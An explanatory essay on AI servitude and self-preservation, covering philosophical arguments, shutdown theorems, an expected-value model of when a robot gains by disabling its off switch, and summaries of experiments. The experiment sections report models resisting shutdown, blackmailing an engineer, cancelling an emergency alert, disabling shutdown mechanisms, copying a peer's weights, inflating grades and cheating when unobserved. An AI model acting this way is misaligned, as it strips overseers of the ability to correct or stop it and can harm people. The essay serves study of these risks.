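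If preferences are what matter, owners might avoid the problem by building machines that prefer to serve. The philosopher Steve Petersen defended building such machines in "The Ethics of Robot Servitude" (2007) and in a later essay, "Designing People to Serve". He imagines a robot that is a person in every morally important sense and loves doing laundry. Nobody has forced it to give up another life, because it never wanted one. Humans didn't choose their basic desires either, which came from evolution and upbringing, yet they can live well by following them. The builder also hasn't made this robot worse off, because with quite different desires it would arguably have been a different robot. Many people find the idea repugnant, but Petersen distrusts such reactions because they have often been wrong.

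Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who have written several papers on AI rights, object that a being can be content and still value itself too little. They imagine a conscious space probe whose designers built it to fly joyfully into the Sun to gather some data. If the probe matters as much as a human being, its joy does not excuse the designers, because they have made something of great worth that sacrifices itself for a modest benefit to others. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore want designers to give any AI with human moral standing appropriate self-respect and the freedom to question the values it started with.

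In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that creating machine servants would impair their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves, even if nearly all of Petersen's favourable conditions were met. The servants he considers are as sophisticated as people, enjoy their work and never have to do anything immoral. They have wanted to serve since they came into existence, and could leave but never will.

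One of Bales's reasons is that a machine has no independent life if it always checks what someone else desires and then desires that. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, although she has other desires and the machine has none. The objection does not apply to Petersen's robot if the robot simply loves laundry and does not care whether anyone needs clean clothes.

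Bales's other reason applies to that robot too. Its makers gave it a love of laundry because they wanted their laundry done. Bales borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele to show that the origin of a desire can matter. In the story, a university dean hypnotises an easygoing academic called Beth to make her as industrious as her colleague Ann. Beth now thinks like Ann, but only Ann seems to be running her own life.

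The story is less convincing when applied to a machine, because the dean overrode what Beth already wanted and Petersen's robot had no earlier wishes to override. Bales recognises this difference and relies instead on the relationship, in which someone has marked out another being as a tool from the start. People who think autonomy depends only on how an agent's mind works now will not accept that, and Bales says he is assuming a theory on which history and relationships count. Even with that assumption, he concludes only that there is a moral reason against creating such servants, which other reasons might outweigh.

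Whatever their moral status, current AI systems meet few of Bales's conditions, since they cannot leave and nobody can confirm that they enjoy anything. The debate still matters for the argument behind *The Matrix*, because a truly willing servant would belong to a subordinate class but have no motive to rebel. Schwitzgebel and Garza's remedy of giving machines proper self-respect would create that motive. A space probe with self-respect might refuse to fly into the Sun, and its owners would then have to deal with a machine that values its own survival because they decided it should.

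### How far the comparison with slavery goes

The comparison with human slavery works best for law and economics. A slave was property that could think, so owners wanted to use the slave's judgement without sharing the proceeds or bearing all the risk. Roman law addressed this with the *peculium*, a fund that the slave managed but the master legally owned. Slaves ran shops and traded with these funds. If the master had not authorised a debt, creditors could normally recover only the value of the fund plus anything the master had gained from the business. Delaware's proposal is broadly similar in that an agent controlled by someone else runs a business with a separate pool of money, and the owner is usually not liable beyond it.

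The comparison with slavery is much weaker as a guide to machines' motives. Enslaved people, including those born into slavery, felt hunger and pain, loved their families and feared death, and would have done so if no one had enslaved them. Masters could punish people for acting on these drives, or exploit the drives by threatening to sell a child, but could not remove them. A machine's preferences come from its training, and its owner can keep changing them. Slavery shows what happens when someone owns beings that already want to be free, so it is not evidence that ownership makes a machine want freedom.

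Training does not guarantee obedience, however, because it can produce tendencies that no one intended. An owner who tries to remove such a tendency may fail, or may remove only its visible signs. Even so, the owner has to find out whether a machine wants to escape, whereas a slaveholder had to assume that the people he owned did.

The history of slave revolts also shows that a motive to rebel is not enough to win. Nearly all enslaved people had reason to rebel, but open revolts were uncommon, and most of them failed. The gladiator Spartacus and his followers defeated several Roman armies from 73 BC, but Crassus destroyed them in 71 BC and crucified about 6,000 prisoners. The one revolt that founded a lasting state began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Enslaved people there outnumbered everyone else by about eight to one, some of them had fought in African wars,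 and the French Revolution had divided the colonists. They won independence after thirteen years of war.

Machines could come to outnumber people by far more than eight to one, but numbers matter less when owners can switch the workers off. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a subordinate group is most dangerous to its masters when it has the means to fight and the masters cannot agree on what to do.

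Slave soldiers had those means from the start because their masters supplied them. Muslim rulers in the Middle Ages bought boys from distant peoples, trained them for years as cavalry and usually freed them afterwards. These soldiers, called mamluks, had no local families to divide their loyalty, and their master had raised and promoted them. They are a closer parallel to AI than plantation slaves, since their owners deliberately shaped their loyalties as well as their skills.

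As-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, built up a large regiment of mamluks in the 1240s. Their training kept them loyal to him for as long as he lived, but their loyalty did not pass to his son and successor, Turanshah, who began giving their positions to his own followers. By then they were the best soldiers in the country. They killed Turanshah in 1250, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest in 1517.

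The mamluks were better fed, better armed and more honoured than almost any other slaves, so hardship does not explain their seizure of power. They also did not rise on behalf of slaves in general, and once in power they kept buying boys and training them as soldiers in the same way.

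## How a machine could come to protect itself

Unlike a mamluk, a machine doesn't start out with a fear of death, so anyone who expects machines to fight for survival has to explain where the tendency would come from. Designers could build it in. A machine could work out that it has to keep running to finish its task. Competition could favour the machines that are hardest to get rid of. A machine could also pick up the tendency from human writing, which is full of people who want to live.

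A machine's tendency to protect itself is a problem for its owners only if the machine can act on it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays games such as chess. MuZero has no information about its off switch and no way of interfering with it, so whether it shuts down depends only on people. To resist shutdown, a machine must be able to represent the switch, prefer staying on to being turned off, and have some means of staying on, such as disabling the switch, copying itself to another server, or making promises or threats.

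### Protection by design

Robot vacuum cleaners have sensors that stop them driving down the stairs, and they return to their chargers when the battery runs low. A spacecraft that detects a serious fault turns off nonessential systems, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions. Engineers add these features because the equipment costs a lot to replace, which is also why Dr Gall makes pain nerves in *R.U.R.* and Asimov's manufacturers install the Third Law.

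This route requires only a designer who thinks the protection is worth building in. It is also the easiest to keep under control, because the designer chooses which dangers the machine avoids. For example, a vacuum cleaner designed to avoid stairs does not try to stop someone from switching it off.

The difficult cases are those where the danger is a person. Companies want their software to keep running when hackers try to stop it, and armies want drones that an enemy cannot disable. Data centres commonly use supervisor programs that restart any service that stops, so an AI agent that someone shuts down there may be running again seconds later. This can happen even if neither the supervisor nor the agent has a goal of survival. But a machine that must resist some people and obey others has to tell them apart, which is hard when an owner has lost the password and looks just like an intruder.

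### Survival as a means

Instrumental convergence could produce self-protection that no designer intended. Omohundro took his version of the argument from economics. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) summarises it as the claim that any system that acts rationally towards a goal will tend to make itself more efficient, guard the goal against changes, acquire resources and avoid destruction. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals is similar. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which sums up the part about survival.

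Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong. If the robot leaves its switch alone, it has a 0.9 chance of success. If it disables the switch first, it is certain to succeed, so disabling the switch gains 0.1. Whether that is enough depends on what stands against it. The robot will disable the switch if

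p × V > c + w

where p is the chance that someone switches it off, V is the value of finishing the task, c is what it costs to disable the switch, and w is the weight the robot gives to obeying its owner.

Suppose the coffee cools while the robot looks for a screwdriver, a loss of 0.03, and the robot gives obedience a weight of 0.05. The total, 0.08, is less than the 0.1 it gains by disabling the switch, so it disables the switch. If obedience has a weight of 0.2 instead, the robot leaves the switch alone. But if it is carrying medicine and a delivery counts as 10, the gain rises to 1, and the robot disables the switch even though obedience still has a weight of 0.2.

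Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Steven Pinker have objected that people who fear clever machines confuse intelligence with ambition. Humans seek dominance because evolution rewarded ancestors who sought it, and a machine without that history could be very intelligent and have no such urge. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a love of power, but it does not apply to the coffee robot, which has no evolved urges and still gains 0.1 by disabling its switch.

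In a 2019 debate with Russell on Facebook, LeCun also pointed out that the robot in the coffee example has no reason to stay on once the coffee arrives. He added that engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He is right about errands, but owners will also want machines to run factories and research programmes, and that work has no definite end. The safeguards amount to making w large, and engineers would have to know that they had succeeded.

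Russell's remedy is to leave the machine unsure of what its owner wants. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes him as writing that such machines "will allow themselves to be switched off". Suppose the coffee robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the delivery is worth 1 and a 10 per cent chance that it will do harm worth −5, perhaps because the drinker has a heart condition. The owner knows which is true and will press the off switch only if the coffee would do harm. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected value of 0.9. Disabling it lowers that to 0.4 (0.9 − 0.5), because the robot would deliver the coffee even when it would do harm.

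There is still a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off, but this is now a reason to leave the switch alone, because the owner knows something the robot does not. If the owner knew no more than the robot and pressed the switch at random one time in ten, leaving it alone would be worth only 0.36, and the robot would do slightly better by disabling it. The remedy therefore depends on the robot continuing to regard its owner as the better judge. A machine that became confident, sometimes correctly, that it understood the task better than its owner would lose this reason to defer.

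### Thornley's theorem

Thornley set out to discover exactly what has to be true of an agent for it to interfere with its own shutdown. He imagines one with three choices: it can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. In the first of his three theorems, these choices affect only the probability of a press. He proves that an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed and also meets six conditions:

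- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what will follow from each action and choosing accordingly.
- It does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
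- Its preferences are consistent, so that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

The proof is simple in outline. Because the agent thinks ahead, it treats its three choices as gambles on the same two outcomes, staying on and going off. Trying to stop the button from being pressed gives it the best chance of staying on, so an agent that prefers to stay on will do that. An agent that prefers to go off will likewise try to get someone to press the button.

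This is the coffee calculation with zero on the right-hand side. In Thornley's set-up the machine loses nothing by interfering, so c is zero. One condition is that it doesn't care whether it has interfered, so w is zero too. Any gain, however small, is then enough to make it interfere.

One solution would be an agent that does not mind whether anyone presses the shutdown button. Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be so neutral. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might have a short run or a long run, and discover between zero and five facts in either. It prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four, it must prefer a long run with five to the short run with three. Each short run can therefore have at most one long run that the agent likes equally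 well. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can be neutral about six at most, and in the other 30 or more it has a preference about when it shuts down. The argument assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects, which philosophers call completeness.

The third theorem considers agents that must give something up to prevent a shutdown. A useful agent has to be patient enough to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Thornley gives the example of an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 at this one. He shows that it would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, so owners cannot rely on the size of the sacrifice to deter an agent from interfering with shutdown.

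Engineers could try to raise w by training the agent to dislike interfering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could tell whether this had worked. Even if they rewarded the agent for letting a person reach the button until it always did so, it might have learned only not to block the way, and still be willing to build a decoy button or talk the person out of pressing the real one. Or it might have learned to dislike all interference, but too weakly, like the robot that obeys when carrying coffee and rebels when carrying medicine.

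Developers could also give up completeness and train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this training makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, an agent can press a button to get three extra moves, enough to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press it, but one that is neutral about the length of its run chooses more or less at random, and would do so even if the extra moves brought a thousand coins. Some owners might accept a less useful agent to get a reliable off switch, but their competitors might not.

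### How many goals lead to survival?

The first theorem applies to an agent that already prefers to stay on. Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why almost any agent would have this preference, and several philosophers have tried to find out how much of that claim they can prove.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. Many of these desires would give Sia little use for Bostrom's instrumental goals. If it wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources or improving its own mind would only delay the milk. Gallow proves that in any single decision between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. If Sia could only disable the switch or leave it alone, and no further choices followed, it would be equally likely to prefer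 either.

The odds change when Sia may have more choices to make later. Suppose being switched off leads to one outcome, staying on lets Sia choose among nine others, and each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite. Sia will then prefer to stay on nine times out of ten. Gallow accepts this bias towards acts that allow more choices later, but he denies that it is a bias towards survival. In his example, the bias favours playing Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing Sia but otherwise brings the same choice again, over a safe option that ends the game.

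The example is less helpful for shutdown. Gallow's safe option keeps Sia alive with nothing left to decide, but switching a machine off normally ends both its operation and its choices, so staying on and having more choices later usually go together.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, or chances of outcomes, that it can bring about. An agent that survives could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it no longer existed, but it also has other options. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it offers all the same options and more. The agent may even give something up or take a risk to get there.

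Real choices are seldom so simple, because protecting oneself tends to close off some options while keeping others open. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable will mainly want to avoid the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please will want to reach the few good ones. He expects convergence to be most useful for predicting the behavior of machines with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less useful in a world like the present one, where no one can gain that much power and trying is dangerous.

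Another difficulty is that whether an act serves a goal depends on what the agent would do otherwise. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of Brett, who has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, whatever else he wants. This should worry Brett's neighbours only if those are his only options. Sharadin's argument is about machines that acquire extreme amounts of resources. He points out that a person with a dollar is as likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum as a person with a million.

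The same point applies to survival. The coffee robot has a reason to disable its switch if the only alternative is to accept a 10 per cent chance of failure. But if its owner would wait on hearing that the coffee is almost ready, the robot may have no reason to disable the switch instead of telling them. Owners could therefore reduce resistance by giving a machine some harmless way to finish its work. This would not help when the owner wants to stop the work itself.

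Gallow agrees with Bostrom about the other half of self-preservation, keeping one's goals from being changed. Sia will later choose the outcome it now prefers if it keeps its desires, but may choose something else if it lets them change. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if they are right, the agent could still resist when someone else tries to change its goals.

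The results about random goals all describe what to expect from a machine when nobody knows anything about its goals. Developers do know something, because they train machines for particular kinds of work. Gallow mentions, but does not pursue, the point that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than some arbitrary thing. Random goals are therefore a poor model of a coffee robot. This does not make the robot safer, though, because wanting to deliver the coffee gives it a reason to stay on.

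### One goal or a whole set

The coffee robot has only one goal, apart from whatever weight it gives to obedience. Thorstad thinks much of the argument's force comes from examples like this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue that thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

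The same applies to shutdown. Even if staying on would help a machine with one of its goals, it may not be best for all its goals, which may include respecting the wishes of the person at the switch. In the coffee formula, those other goals are part of w, and Thorstad objects that people who predict resistance rarely give a reason for thinking w is small.

Thorstad makes a related objection to Thornley's first theorem. His dog prefers to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to, so its preference depends on whether anyone has asked. A machine might likewise prefer to stay on until somebody objects, and then prefer to shut down. A request to shut down is also evidence that something has gone wrong, as it was for the robot that was unsure about the coffee. And a machine that cares about people's wishes will care whether it defied one, so it will fail Thornley's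 condition that it not care whether it interfered.

Thornley could agree with all of this, because he offers the theorem as a guide to which conditions engineers should try to break. He and Thorstad disagree instead about how hard this condition is to break. Thornley thinks training might leave an agent with only a patchwork of specific aversions, and that nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to tell whether it has. Thorstad expects something more like general good sense. He argues that someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an albino snake just because the situation is new. His dog often disobeys him but will not eat him, and he thinks failing to do everything people want is likewise a long way from ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe.

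To show a chatbot's good sense, Thorstad asked it whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. This shows that the chatbot can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes one. It is weaker evidence of what a system would do if someone were about to cancel a task it had worked on for weeks, and it could stall in much less monstrous ways.

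Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that machines would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would destroy humanity's future. The third premise of the argument behind *The Matrix* requires much less. A machine could delay a shutdown by an hour, or secretly keep a backup, without being willing to harm anyone. Thorstad's objections leave that kind of self-protection quite possible, but they make it much harder to assume that it would lead to war.

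### Selection

Machines that last could become common even if none of them ever reasoned about its own survival. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection can happen without genes, as long as things vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems differ, developers build new ones partly from the code and output of old ones, and customers keep some and drop others. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power, because anyone who holds back will lose ground to rivals.

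A small difference in how long systems last can add up quickly. Suppose a company has 1,000 copies each of two office agents that work equally well. Every month its managers retire 10 per cent of the remaining copies of the first agent but only 5 per cent of the second, because the second keeps its records in a format that is awkward to move. After two years, about 80 copies of the first and 290 of the second are left. The second agent then makes up almost four fifths of the total, although it has no goal of surviving and has not resisted anybody.

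People may even resist a machine's removal on its behalf. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users had grown fond of. They complained, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers.

Buyers' preference for obedient machines should work against self-protection, but only where buyers can notice disobedience. People have bred dogs to be friendlier than wolves, and customers would likewise return a machine that resisted being switched off. LeCun and Pinker's point about evolution supports this comparison, since the struggle that made animals aggressive was nothing like a market in which humans choose. But a system that behaves well whenever anyone is checking will sell as well as one that always behaves.

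Customers like many of the features that make a system hard to remove, such as a memory of their preferences, close links to their other software and a pleasant manner. Selection by buyers therefore seems more likely to produce machines that people are reluctant to switch off than machines that fight back, which is more or less what Butler predicted in 1863.

A harsher kind of selection can happen during training. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every box it stacks, but a supervisor sometimes stops it early by pressing a red button. On a few runs the robot happens to park in front of the button, so it keeps working and earns more. Training then strengthens whatever the robot did on its best runs, including parking there. *The Law of Stop* cites Orseau and Armstrong, who warned that a learning agent might come to disable the button in this way. According to Chin, Palisade Research, which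 tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thinks that rewarding language models for correct answers in mathematics and programming may similarly teach them to get around obstacles, including instructions.

A machine can learn to protect itself only if it is able to interfere with being stopped during training and is rewarded for doing so. Developers can remove the incentive by not counting interrupted runs against the machine, or by penalising interference when they see it. They have far more control over training than over a market, provided they recognise when a robot is deliberately blocking its stop button.

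### Imitation

Language models first learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote. In that text, characters who learn that someone is about to kill them usually plead, bargain, run or fight. Intelligent machines in stories often resist too. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL 9000 kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. A model that has learned how such scenes tend to go may behave the same way in a similar situation.

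LeCun and Pinker are right that evolution gave humans the will to live and that no machine has been through the same process. But developers have trained models on human writing, which records what people want and fear. A model could therefore learn to behave like an evolved creature without having evolved, and perhaps without having any of the feelings.

Playing a part is harmless for a chatbot that only talks, but an agent acts by writing text, such as commands to a computer or emails to staff. If it writes the command that a frightened character would write, the computer will carry it out.

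A stronger reply is that human writing does not consistently favor self-preservation. It includes soldiers who obey fatal orders, philosophers who accept death calmly, and many loyal robots. After a model has learned to predict text, developers also train it further to give it the character of a helpful assistant. Which example the model follows may depend on which story its situation most resembles.

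Imitation and instrumental convergence predict different behaviour. A machine that protects itself to finish a task should stop doing so once the task is done, or if another machine will finish it just as well. A machine that is imitating a story might resist shutdown even when it has nothing left to do, and might not resist if the shutdown notice read like routine maintenance.

### Whether servitude adds anything

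The coffee calculation does not depend on who owns the robot, how many hours it works or whether anyone thanks it, and none of Thornley's conditions concerns how people treat the agent. If the owner paid the robot and gave it weekends off, it would still gain 0.1 by disabling the switch, provided that its goal and the chance of being switched off stayed the same. The robot would have more reason to interfere if a kind owner planned to replace it next month than if a cruel owner planned to keep it for ever.

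Servitude could matter most directly through imitation. People have written a great deal about slaves who rebel, and little of the writing that is popular today takes the master's side. A model might follow those stories if its instructions describe it as a slave, but might not if they describe it as a colleague. In that case, the owner's choice of words would affect the machine's behavior even though its legal status did not.

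Ownership can also change the numbers in the coffee calculation. If the owner can replace the robot at will, the chance that someone switches it off might be 50 per cent instead of 10. The gain from disabling the switch would then be 0.5, and a weight of 0.2 on obedience would no longer prevent this. The odds would be the same for a well-treated machine if its owner were equally quick to replace it.

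The law matters because it determines what happens to a machine nobody wants any more. A human employee who loses a job can look for another and pursue the same goals there, but an owned machine may be shut down. B1-66ER faced destruction because its owner had decided to replace it with a better model. If its goal was to keep a house clean, and it had been free to leave, it could have cleaned somebody else's.

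## What experiments show about self-preservation in current AI

Researchers have tested whether language models resist shutdown and, if so, whether they do it to finish a task, to imitate characters in stories or to survive. They usually give a model a task inside a simulated computer system and let it find out that someone is about to shut it down. The shutdown isn't real, and some of the models suspect that it isn't.

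### A maths quiz with a shutdown warning

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen models worked through simple maths problems. The model entered a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned it that entering the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

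Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. He finds this unsurprising, because the testers had told the models to solve problems and given them no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt the work.

When the testers told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the testers added that the instruction applied even if the work was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

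The position of the instruction mattered too. Developers put rules that should outrank a user's requests in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was there. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* gives Grok 4's rate as 97 per cent with the instruction in the system prompt and 93 per cent with no instruction. *The Law of Stop* concludes that an instruction, however firm, is only one more consideration for a model to weigh.

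Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about what people wanted. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they built a similar quiz for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning. They used a stricter measure, counting any response except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, even if the model only looked around the system first. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of trials without an instruction to allow shutdown and in 84 per cent with one. When it failed despite the instruction, it was trying to finish the problems or save answers it had not yet submitted. In 89 per cent of those failures, it also expressed uncertainty about whether the warning was part of the real puzzle.

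Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told the model that allowing shutdown came before everything else, and that the way to do so was to keep asking for problems. Compliance rose to 100 per cent over 1,000 trials, and stayed at 100 per cent when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting, over 500 trials each. In a final test, they restored the original wording but announced the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

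These results fit the coffee calculation well. A clear instruction gives obedience more weight, and once the task is finished, the model gains nothing by staying on. A strong wish to survive would not have disappeared when the quiz ended. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild one could exist but be outweighed by a stronger tendency to follow instructions, and they do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere. In their title, Schlatter and colleagues also attribute shutdown resistance to incomplete tasks, so the two groups seem to disagree more about how worrying the resistance is than about its cause.

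In the discussion under the post, one reader objected that instrumental convergence predicts that a model will resist shutdown for the sake of a task. A defender of the experiment replied that the source of the goal matters, because if the model takes its goal from an instruction, another instruction can limit it. A goal that the model carried from one job to the next would be much harder to control, and the quiz provides little evidence of one.

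### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested models in a scenario that Anthropic had first tried on its own model Claude Opus 4 (Fortune, 2025). The model worked for a fictional company and could read the company's email. It learned from the messages that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. News Ghana reports that Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in about 84 per cent of runs.

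Lynch and colleagues extended the test to sixteen models from several companies. Cheung's *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree* reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 did so 80 per cent of the time. In a more extreme version, an executive was running out of oxygen in a server room and the model could cancel the emergency alert. News Ghana reports that models cancelled it about 60 per cent of the time on average.

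The scenario encourages blackmail by giving the model a secret, a deadline and no ordinary way to object. The instructions may also push models towards it. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes Google DeepMind research from March 2026 that traced such behaviour largely to prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal. Without that language, models almost never schemed to avoid shutdown, and businesses hardly ever use such language in practice.

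Emphasis on a goal cannot explain every case. In one condition, Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement would have the same priorities as they did. Most of them still blackmailed someone. Some reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others doubted what they had been told about the replacement, and a few declared that self-preservation was critical. The coffee calculation predicts no resistance here, because the replacement would do the job just as well. Imitation, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up could explain the blackmail, and Lynch and colleagues thought the cause was probably a mixture.

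Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that Anthropic said in 2025 it had not seen this behaviour in real use of Claude. She also reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched 180,000 transcripts of people using AI between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 698 cases, about one in 260, in which an AI system went against the user's intentions or acted covertly or deceptively. The count includes many kinds of misbehaviour, so it does not measure how often AI systems act to preserve themselves.

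Anthropic's later models rarely resort to blackmail in this test. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), focuses on other failures in newer models, such as sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight models tested would cheat to save another AI system at least some of the time. Cheating in this way does nothing for a model's own survival, and it also means failing at the assigned task.

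The models did office work for a fictional AI company. In some scenarios, a model graded another system's work, and an honest grade would lead to that system's shutdown. In others, it managed files on a server, including the other system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody asked it to protect the other system. Company documents or a summary of the model's own memory described the other system and how well the two had worked together.

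Models protected a peer by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the peer's weights to another server. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Some models cheated only when they did not think people were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, calling it unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. Models did less for peers that had been uncooperative, but still protected some of them.

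The presence of a peer also made models more likely to resist their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown in 1 per cent of trials when alone and in 31 per cent when it had information about a peer. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that the other system would "lose its partner" without it.

Potter and colleagues suggested, in a passage Rogelberg quotes, that this might be "something resembling AI solidarity". They also gave more mundane explanations: the models might be playing a role or repeating patterns from human writing about loyalty, or safety training might have taught them to avoid harm so broadly that they avoid harming software too. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know which explanation was right.

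A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, provides the best evidence against solidarity among AIs. It tested five of the models and found the same tendency to favour trusted peers, although Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The four models in that test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which looks more like a general reluctance to get anyone dismissed than solidarity with other AIs.

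AI agents that resist shutting down other AI systems are a serious problem for a company that uses one system to supervise another. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes a study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford in which agents had to monitor another system and switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases. One agent compared shutdown to murder if the other system would lose its memory or identity.

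A shared reluctance to see anyone shut down could be enough for machines to act together against their owners, even if they felt no solidarity. But that reluctance would also give them a reason not to harm people if it extended to humans, as it did in the replication.

### Survival or unfinished work?

Developers train chatbots to say that they have no wish to survive, so asking them about it is not much use. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent decisions instead. They showed each model test scores for two AI systems, one already in use and a slightly better candidate to replace it, and asked whether to switch. The model answered once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one, with the same scores both times. A model's self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000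 such scenarios in which it chose to keep the old system when playing the old one and to switch when playing the new one.

Of 23 models, 13 had bias rates above 40 per cent. The highest was 77.7 per cent, for a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning first, and the lowest was 3.5 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biased models brought up switching costs and risks that the scenario had not mentioned when they played the old system, but dismissed the same costs when they played the candidate. The bias was greatest when the candidate was less than two percentage points better, and it usually shrank when models had more time to reason. The rate for one small model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 85.6 per cent to 41.6 per cent when it reasoned before answering.

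A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent on this measure, but it would vote against itself in both roles just as often. Migliarini and colleagues found that outcome extremely rare, so the bias is real. It is less clear that the bias is towards survival, because the model also argues for installing the candidate, which is not yet running and has no position to preserve. The same pattern would appear if the model argued for whichever side it was assigned, as a lawyer does.

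In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) made the setting as ordinary as they could. Each of their seven office tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually forbids. In one task, an agent has to submit its analyses before someone decommissions the machine it is working on, and it could interfere with the shutdown to gain time. Other tasks involve a budget shortfall or a place in the computing queue, so only some of the shortcuts are forms of self-preservation.

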